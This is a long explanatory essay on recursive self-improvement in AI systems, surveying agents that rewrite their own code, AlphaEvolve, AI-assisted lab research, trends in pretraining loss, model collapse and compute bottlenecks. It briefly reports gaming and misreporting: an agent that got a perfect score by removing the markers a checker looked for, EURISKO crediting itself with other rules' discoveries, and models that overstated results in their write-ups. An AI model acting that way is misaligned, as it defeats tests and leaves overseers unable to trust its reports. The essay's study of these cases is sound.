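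Many agents now keep libraries of this kind, in which each skill is a written procedure with some code attached. Chen and colleagues cite a benchmark on which human-written skills raised agents' success rate by 16.2 points, while skills written by language models made no measurable difference. An agent can evidently add skills to its library without getting better at its tasks or at writing new skills.

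A model can change its weights by training on data it generates. In a method called STaR, the model attempts a set of problems, trains on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and tries again. If it solves 300 of 1,000 problems, training on those 300 solutions might let it solve 400, which gives it more to train on in the next round. This improves part of the system that does the improving, because the model writes the training data. But people wrote the training procedure, and the correct answers used to check the model's work come from outside it.

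Newer systems let the model invent the problems too. In R-Zero, one copy of a model sets problems that another copy can only just solve, and both train on the results. A system called POISE instead searches for better algorithms for training language models. The algorithms it finds could help train the model that later runs the search.

### An agent that rewrites its own code

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are nearly impossible to find for a useful program. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces the proof with a test on a set of programming tasks. If a changed agent does well, the system builds on it.

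The agent consists of a language model and a program that supplies the model's tools and instructions. The starting version had only two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. The agent can rewrite all of this program, but the model's weights stay the same.

The system keeps an archive of agents. In each round it selects some as parents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A parent reads the records of tasks it failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The changed copy attempts the programming tasks and joins the archive if it can still edit code. Because the archive also holds mediocre agents, the system can return to a change that looked useless and combine it with a later one. Yudkowsky had argued that evolution almost never makes pairs of changes that help only together, and an archive partly overcomes this limitation.

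After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults, had risen from 20% to 50%. In another run, the score on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to write several solutions and choose among them.

These gains alone don't show that the improver got better. In the most informative comparison, the original agent made all the changes instead of the improved agents, and the score levelled off at about 39%. The original agent could therefore account for about 19 of the 30 points gained, and the other 11 came from letting better agents do the rewriting. A run without the archive, which always built on the latest version, reached only about 23%. This is a small but measured case of recursive self-improvement, though chance may explain some of the 11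 points, because a full run took two weeks and cost around $22,000, so there were few repeats.

A better editing tool helps a model apply what it can already do, but at some point the remaining failures come from the model itself. The agents also could not improve the search that produced them, because the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents were fixed.

In a separate experiment, the task was to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the checking software looked for. More than forty years earlier, EURISKO's rule H59 had done something similar by crediting itself with other rules' discoveries.

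Later systems have loosened the remaining restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. Suppose agent A scores 50% and its descendants average 48%, while agent B scores 45% and its descendants average 60%. The system would build on B. This comes close to measuring what recursive self-improvement requires, since an agent can be good at fixing software without being good at producing better agents. Another successor, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task.

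According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. They come closer to strong self-improvement than the original Darwin Gödel Machine did, because less of that procedure is fixed. But an agent that can rewrite the procedure may not be able to improve it much, and the underlying model still limits the agent.

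### A system that speeds up its own training

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves programs for other purposes, including training the models it runs on. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs, each representing a possible solution. A language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. The model then makes further changes to the best programs.

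One of the programs Google DeepMind gave AlphaEvolve to improve was a kernel, a short routine that runs over and over, for multiplying large tables of numbers. An evaluator can check that the kernel's answers are still correct and time how long it takes to run. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster on average, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write its changes, so it slightly sped up the development of its own successor.

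AlphaEvolve made one routine run 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%. A routine that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so this one must have taken up only about 5% of training. Even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that 5%. Google DeepMind also reported a better way to schedule work in its data centres, which recovered 0.7% of the company's computing power, and a simpler circuit for its AI chips.

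These savings are valuable to a company of Google's size, but they create a very weak feedback loop, because a model that costs 1% less to train is hardly any better at finding the next saving. For this loop, k, the size of the further gains that each gain sets off, is far closer to 0 than to 1. For k to be large, AlphaEvolve would have to find ways to make the models more capable as well as cheaper.

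In mathematics, AlphaEvolve's gains ran out for a different reason, which is that no search can improve on a known answer when it is already the best possible. A group of mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, and it matched the best known result on most of them and improved on several.

People also do more of the work than the description of the loop suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They worked out many details of what they wanted only after seeing early results. For example, someone who asks for a way to pack circles into a square might forget to rule out tiny overlaps and get a record packing that depends on them.

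### Which of these changed the improver

A system called A-Evolve-Training comes closer to building a successor. Chen and colleagues report that it ran the later stages of training for a model with 30 billion weights, over several weeks and without human help. It proposed changes to the data and training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided which changes to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry, and came eighth out of roughly 4,000.

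Partway through, the system's internal measure of progress was reaching record highs while its score on the external target stayed the same. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a reason to reject a candidate. It had changed how it judged candidates, which is part of the mechanism that makes the improvements. But it could do so only because it had an external score to compare with, and people had chosen both the goal and the range of changes it could try.

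| System | What it changes | Does the improver change? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | One answer | No |
| Voyager | A library of skills | No, although more skills make new ones easier to build |
| STaR | The model's weights | Partly: the model writes better training data, by a fixed procedure |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's code | Partly: better agents rewrite the code, but the weights and the search stay fixed |
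| Hyperagents | The agent's code and the way it modifies itself | Yes, apart from the underlying model |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs for many purposes | Barely: its models become slightly cheaper to train |
| A-Evolve-Training | A model's weights, data and training recipe | Partly: it revised how it judged candidates |

Chen and colleagues conclude that many of the gains from self-changing agents come from better engineering around the model, not from recursive self-improvement. The systems in the table support this. Even in those where the improver changed, people had fixed some important part of it in advance.

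### AI at work inside the labs

The largest self-improvement process spans whole companies rather than a single program, with AI models helping people build the next models. By May 2026, Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its software, according to company figures that Chen and colleagues cite.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the typical researcher there made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026. By mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, and the typical researcher was using more than $600 of computing on them per day. OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated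 researcher by March 2028.

According to the same account, people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output. When agents successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time. Researchers ran more experiments than before, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a great deal.

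Counts of code and agent hours therefore overstate the effect on research. Anthropic reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates in METR's *Notes* that individual researchers became somewhat more than twice as productive. Even that would not double the pace of progress. If half of research time were spent waiting for experiments to run, doubling the speed of the other half would make the whole process only a third faster.

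### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a measure of the models themselves. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Its loss on a piece of text it has not seen is

loss = −(average of log P)

where P is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If P were always 1/2, the loss would be about 0.69, using natural logarithms. Better predictions bring it closer to zero.

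OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022, and by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, from February 2026. At each step, a model is in effect choosing between a number of equally likely tokens. A year at the old rate reduced that number by 2%, and a year at the new rate would reduce it by 14%. Based on the usual relationship between computing power and loss, progress should have slowed.

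The timing is wrong for self-improvement to be the main cause of this acceleration, although a self-improving process would produce a similar pattern. The loss began to fall faster with models released around February. OpenAI must have developed them earlier, when most of its researchers made little use of agents. Agents did not overtake human researchers in total working time until June, though they may well have contributed to the models released later in the year.

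Part of the sevenfold difference also has a more ordinary explanation, which is that progress in the earlier period was slow. In a forum comment on METR's analysis, gw (2026, *gw's Shortform*) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a large amount of unused computing power within a few months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

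OpenAI's sample for this measure was small. The company also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may distort comparisons over time. A model trained on more code in a similar style could also improve on this sample without improving as much at anything else.

Loss also leaves out the effects of later stages of training. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. So a slow fall in loss before 2026 did not mean slow progress.

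Broader measures of capability show a milder acceleration. Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, at about the time reasoning models arrived. The writer nostalgebraist argues in the forum thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that this acceleration came mainly from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar amount in late 2025. Reasoning training could explain both changes if Anthropic adopted it on a large scale later than OpenAI. Many people credited coding agents with the second change, but agents were too weak to have caused the first.

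### Better methods, more data or more chips

In December 2026 Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to OpenAI's figures with his company's own in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that algorithmic progress had contributed more than anything else to models' recent gains in capability. Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some of these were among the most capable anywhere. That favours Yudkowsky's view that redesign can achieve a great deal on existing hardware. But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which new methods work.

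"Algorithmic progress" usually means any gain that doesn't come from more computing power, so it can include better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the gains due to data from those due to training recipes. They took the best public recipe and the best public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on various combinations, and compared how well the models answered questions. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they would make training about 44 times as efficient.

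The gain from data came partly from new information and partly from better selection. The 2019 collection contained only about 9 billion tokens, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. Later collections added new text by drawing on the whole internet, but they also used better filters, some of them trained to predict which pages would help a model. A filter adds no information, so that part of the gain is closer to the vision software that learns to notice steam.

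Patel and Han warn that their result may not hold for the largest models, which can train on a lot of poor text without much harm. They also think better recipes matter most in making very large training runs possible at all, which an experiment with small models can't show. They add that much of the progress in data came from trying different selections of text and measuring the results, which automated researchers could do well.

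### Choosing experiments and inventing methods

How well models do research therefore matters more than how much code they write. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether a model could choose good experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 human experts worked on a set of eight open-ended problems in AI research. They designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Compared with the best human attempt on each problem, Opus 5.5 used computing 2.3 times as efficiently. If the best expert needed 230 hours of computer time to reach a given result, the model would need about 100.

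Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. That rate implies that the December models were only about a quarter as efficient as the best experts. The result matters because computing power limits how many experiments a lab can run, so a researcher who chooses them well gets more from the same chips.

A second test, from October 2026, suggests the opposite. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. They could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had made training 40% cheaper, the models' methods would have made it 6% and less than 1% cheaper. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups.

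Two newer models did better, though neither fully solved the problem. Their training data already included the human method, so their results are weak evidence about whether they could have invented it. This difficulty will recur in such tests, because each new model is trained on more of the research that people might want it to rediscover.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, avoided the difficulty by using two research questions whose answers were still unpublished. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original researchers read both results and rejected them.

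These findings are compatible. TasteVal supplied the problem and the measure of success, so the model had to spend a limited budget well. In the other two tests, it had to come up with a worthwhile idea or a convincing piece of research. METR (2026) describes a similar pattern in terms of money. Agents do better than people when the budget for a problem is small and worse when it is large, because extra spending helps agents less. METR calls the budget at which people draw level the agent's "expenditure horizon". If agents gained as much from extra spending as people do, there might be no such point, which would satisfy many definitions of automated AI research.

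The tests also have limits. They cover only two research questions and one training method, and Opus 5.5, which did well on TasteVal, is newer than the models that did badly in Epoch AI's tests. At a doubling every three months, results from a single autumn could soon be out of date.

### Is this recursive self-improvement?

Whether this counts as recursive self-improvement depends on what we mean by the system. If the system is a single AI model, it mostly doesn't. Claude helps people at Anthropic train another model rather than rewriting itself, and the training relies on chips made by other companies and data that comes partly from outside. A seed AI was supposed to understand its own design well enough to take over this work.

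If the system is the whole AI company, then it does improve itself in a weak sense, because better models help its researchers develop better models. Yudkowsky distinguished human culture from strong self-improvement because culture left the brains that produced it unchanged. That is no longer entirely true in AI labs, where the previous model now does some of the thinking that goes into each new one.

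Unlike Engelbart's tools, which never took over the thinking, Opus 5.5 can choose experiments better than experts do. But nobody has measured k for a whole lab. That would require knowing how much faster each model arrived because of the one before it, after subtracting the effects of additional chips, data and staff. We can't work this out from the acceleration in pretraining loss, because the models, chips, data and staff all changed at the same time.

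Economists have tried to estimate whether extra thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Whitfill and Wu, who used data from four leading labs between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model suggests that it can, so AI researchers might speed up progress even with a fixed number of chips. When the model accounts for the growing size of the most advanced experiments, it suggests the opposite. The data fit both versions and end before AI agents did much research.

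On Yudkowsky's scale of epochs, AI is furthest along in the share of the work it does. It is in the fourth epoch for programming and choosing experiments, where it makes the same kinds of improvement as people and is sometimes better at them. Its understanding of the program around it is also in the fourth epoch, since a model can explain how that program affects its behaviour and can add to it, but it understands its own weights much less well.

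AI is furthest behind in finding new kinds of improvement. It usually has something left to try, but tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the important new directions still come mainly from people, as in the third epoch. The ladder question depends on this ability, because a system that exhausts one kind of improvement needs to find another.

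## 2025 and 2026: what self-improvement still needs from outside

A system that can always find something to change won't keep improving unless it can tell good changes from bad ones. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* notes that Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own draft, usually stops helping after a few rounds. A-Evolve-Training got past a similar point only because it could compare its internal scores with a public leaderboard.

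Hector Zenil and two colleagues make a general argument of this kind in the latest version of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). They maintain that a model is not recursively improving itself just because it writes its successor's training data.

Suppose a model completes the sentence "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney" 70% of the time and "Canberra" 30% of the time. A successor that trains on those sentences has this average loss:

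loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

Q is the old model's set of probabilities and R is the new one's. H(Q) measures how unpredictable the old model's text is, which the new model can't change. D(Q‖R) measures how far the new model's probabilities differ from the old ones, and it reaches zero only when they match. Perfect training therefore produces a copy that is still most likely to answer Sydney. If the system also grades its answers against the majority answer, Sydney's share will rise towards 100%, making the model's answers more consistent but less often correct.

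Zenil and colleagues ran a small test of this with 48 hidden rules, each generating a sequence of ones and zeros. A program saw eight digits, chose a rule that fitted them, and then added one digit to its evidence in each of 14 rounds.

| Source of each new digit | Accuracy on later digits | Hidden rules found |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own prediction | 53.8% | 2.1% |
| The true digit at a random position | 99.0% | 87.5% |
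| The true digit where the leading rules disagreed most | 100% | 100% |

In all three versions, the chosen rule agreed perfectly with the evidence the program had accepted, so agreement couldn't show which version was working. The closed version could hardly have done better, since a rule's own predictions can never contradict it. The test was also easier than science because the correct rule was always on a list of 11,250 candidates.

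A companion experiment found that programs could improve their predictions without new evidence. With the first 16 digits fixed, programs that searched through longer rules predicted the rest better. The best reached 75% accuracy, while a small neural network that learned only to predict the next digit reached 54%. This is consistent with the old bound on Kolmogorov complexity, which doesn't limit how much a system can work out from the information it already has.

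Zenil and colleagues think a self-improving system needs something that can prove it wrong, which need not be a person. A second model may be a poor choice. In their tests of 26 language models, departures from an ideal predictor were more alike within a family (a correlation of 0.47) than between families (0.29). They chose this comparison after another had found no family effect, so the result is only a hint.

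### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy that can occur when each generation of a model trains on the output of the previous one. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) credits Shumailov and colleagues with first formalising it and demonstrating it in a small language model. One cause is random sampling error.

A hypothetical model has learned from 100 recipes, one of which uses saffron. It writes 100 new recipes, each with a 1% chance of including saffron, and its successor learns only from those, without anyone tasting the dishes. The chance that none of the new recipes includes saffron is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if that happens, saffron never returns. If two recipes include it, the next model will use saffron twice as often. If this process continues indefinitely, there is a 99% chance that saffron disappears and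 a 1% chance that every recipe ends up with it.

A larger sample slows the process. With N recipes in each generation, an average of 1/N of the variety is lost per generation, so a million recipes would lose only a millionth. But rare knowledge is the most vulnerable, and an ingredient that appears in one recipe in a million would still have a 37% chance of vanishing in the first generation.

Developers can avoid this by keeping some of the original data. Zenil and colleagues calculate how much is enough in a simple model that ignores sampling luck, and the answer depends on the total correction over time. If real recipes make up half of the first new batch, a third of the second, a quarter of the third and so on, the original error shrinks towards zero, even though the share of real recipes does too. If the shares are a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, half the error remains forever.

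*Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) similarly concludes that a loop's stability depends on its connection to an outside source of variety. Variety alone can't be enough for improvement, since a stream of random words would also supply it.

Even an outside judge may not be enough. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) describes models that trained on their own solutions to programming problems, with software marking each solution as right or wrong. Their performance rose and then collapsed, even though the software was still marking their solutions. The experiments used one family of models and one training method, so the pattern may not be general.

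### When a learner becomes too flexible

A self-improving system can also become too complex for the data it has. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) proved a theorem about when this removes the guarantee that a system can learn.

They measure capacity by the largest number of examples to which a family of rules can assign every possible pattern of yes and no answers. Rules based on polynomials of degree nine can do this for ten points on a line. Such a rule could fit the ten labels perfectly even if they were chosen by coin toss, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the rule will label an eleventh point correctly. A learner that may raise the degree whenever this improves the fit can keep doing so indefinitely and appear to improve each time.

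According to the theorem, learning remains possible for every source of data if and only if the full set of rules the system could ever reach by modifying itself has finite capacity. The limit has to apply to all these rules taken together, because a system that can choose among a billion families of rules has plenty of flexibility even if each family contains only one rule and so has none by itself.

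The proof assumes that examples are independent draws from a source that doesn't change, that the system has separate examples for testing itself, and that no single error can count for more than a fixed amount. It considers changes to one kind of component at a time and ignores computing time. It also requires learning to work for every source of data, which is especially strict. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often do far better than such worst-case results suggest, so a system that crosses the boundary loses the guarantee but may still learn well. A real computer also has finite memory, which limits its capacity, but the limit may be so high that the guarantee would require more examples than anybody has.

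Their remedy is to accept a change only if it meets two conditions. It must reduce the error on the separate test examples by more than the test's uncertainty plus a set margin, and it must keep the system within a capacity limit set before the test. If the system starts with an error of 30%, the best rule within the limit has an error of 10%, and every accepted change removes at least one percentage point, there can be at most 20 changes. To improve further safely, the system needs a higher limit, which requires more examples.

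The system also must not be able to weaken the gates. Lenat's group reached the same conclusion when it set aside a core of EURISKO's code that the program could not modify.

### Rules and proof checkers

The outside signal doesn't have to come through a new sense. In 2017 AlphaZero generated its own games of chess and Go, but the rules determined who had won. If it wrongly rated giving away its queen as a strong move, it would lose games, and training would make the move less likely. Ray (2025), in *AI has grown beyond human knowledge, says Google's DeepMind unit*, describes the method as reinforcement learning. The rules were also software, so they were "outside" only in the sense that AlphaZero couldn't change them.

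In mathematics, a proof checker can do this job. For example, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge worked with Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He published the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, day and night, would take 197 days.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reported that all 175,187 of the proof's modules compiled and that its main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. One of the checkers took less than 28 minutes. None of these results depended on Claude's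 confidence in the proof.

Checkers can have bugs too. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models had become very good at finding these bugs, and that some people worried an AI might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an AI try this unless asked to. He responded by writing a checker with a formal proof of its correctness.

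A checker also can't verify that a theorem means what people think it means. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the short statement that a person still has to read. That statement includes extra claims about relatives of the function in Riemann's conjecture. In two of these, changing one symbol to let a quantity equal zero, instead of requiring it to be greater than zero, would allow counterexamples and make the theorem false. The statement of the original hypothesis was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

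The proof required no new measurements of the world, because its result already followed from the axioms. A system with a checker can keep making this kind of progress for a long time, but it can't use the checker to decide which theorems are worth proving.

### When only a measurement will do

No checker can determine from axioms whether a drug is safe or how long a battery will last. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) contrasts AI research, where agents can quickly test a change, with fields such as biology, where real-world feedback may be slower, noisier or more expensive.

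Suppose an AI designs a battery that has to survive 1,000 charging cycles of two hours each. A full test takes 83 days, so the AI can complete only about four rounds of design and testing a year, even if it thinks a thousand times faster. With a hundred test rigs, it can try 400 designs a year, but it still learns from the results only four times.

Better processing might make testing much faster. If the AI learned to predict a battery's life from its first 100 cycles, a test would take about eight days, and there could be more than 40 rounds a year. To learn this, it would first need data from batteries that had been tested until they failed, and it would have to keep testing some that way in case a new design failed differently. Benthall was right that getting data requires interacting with the world, but a clever system can need less interaction.

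A self-improving AI can also choose its measurements well. When the program in Zenil and colleagues' experiment chose which digit to look at, it found the hidden rule in about 5.0 rounds on average, compared with 7.3 when the digits were picked at random. Claude Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal suggest that AI is becoming good at this kind of choice, at least in AI research.

### Learning from experience

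David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend AlphaZero's way of learning to the world at large. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that AI agents will have long streams of experience instead of short conversations, and will observe and act on their surroundings as well as converse. They also expect agents to be rewarded for the consequences of their actions, instead of for how a person judges those actions beforehand, and to reason about experience in ways that need not resemble human thought.

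Silver and Sutton argue that progress from imitating people is slowing, according to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025). OpenAI's figures for 2026 fit this poorly, because its models' predictions of text improved much faster than before. But Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress, so Silver and Sutton may just have made their claim too early.

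They date the new era from 2024 and AlphaProof, a system that earned a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, AlphaProof learned through "continual interaction with a formal proving system". This use of "experience" is broad enough to cover both a proof checker and a thermometer. A system can learn from either that it was wrong, but only the thermometer provides a fact that the system couldn't have worked out itself.

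Success is harder to define outside games and proofs. Silver and Sutton suggest that a small amount of human guidance could select and combine measurements into a reward. *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that they don't explain how, or what an agent should do when two signals conflict. An agent can also learn the wrong thing from a real measurement of the outside world. A robot cook that takes empty plates as evidence of good food, for example, might discover that smaller portions produce more of them. More experience would make it better at serving small portions until somebody added another signal, such as whether the diners were still hungry.

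### Would experiments slow down AI research?

AI research has much faster feedback than battery design, but its experiments need chips. Researchers disagree about whether progress would keep accelerating if AI systems took over all the thinking in AI research while the supply of chips stayed fixed. Some think a shortage of experiments would soon slow it.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets out the disagreement with a formula from economics:

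speed = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is computing power and L is research labour, with both set to 1 today. The number ρ (rho) describes how easily one can replace the other. If it is below zero, extra labour eventually stops helping because there is too little computing power to go with it. The formula gives these speeds when only labour grows:

| ρ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times | Unlimited labour |
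|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2.4 times today's speed | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |

The first row is close to an estimate for American manufacturing, where more workers can't do much without more machines. Epoch AI used that estimate to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would fade before making AI ten times as efficient, though it admitted that nobody had a good estimate for AI research itself. On this view, AI progress would speed up severalfold at most, then slow down as good ideas became harder to find.

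Forethought thinks ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, so a shortage of computing power would matter only late in the process. One reason is that doubling an algorithm's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many experiments, whereas a factory worker can't double the number of machines by thinking. Sceptics reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models are informative. But the number of such experiments the world could run had been falling for ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, and Forethought sees no sign that this slowed progress in algorithms.

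It gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements in a single year, without new hardware, could be worth at least a 100,000-fold increase in training computation. In another analysis, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Forethought predicts that AI progress over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as recent progress, and might be more than ten times as fast. It doesn't expect progress to be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

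The available data don't settle whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how easily labs can substitute labour for computing power, on a scale where values above 1 favour an explosion and values below 1 mostly rule it out. The estimate is 2.58 if total computing power matters, and −0.10 if the number of experiments near the size of the largest models matters instead. Negative values are impossible in the paper's model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

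Both estimates rest on only 27 yearly observations. Lacking better figures, Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every lab always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if this ratio has changed. The second estimate therefore supports the sceptics only weakly, and the first supports the other side not much more strongly.

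Chan and colleagues cite estimates of what would happen without such a shortage. These use a quantity called r, which works much like k. A fully automated research process speeds up if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1. The central estimates for three areas of AI research are between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

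Something else would probably get in the way, if only because training a large model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed, since nobody knows whether experiments have to grow with the largest models to stay useful. They suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how much computing power limits their progress. Better estimates of r would also need figures for how companies divide research spending among staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers.
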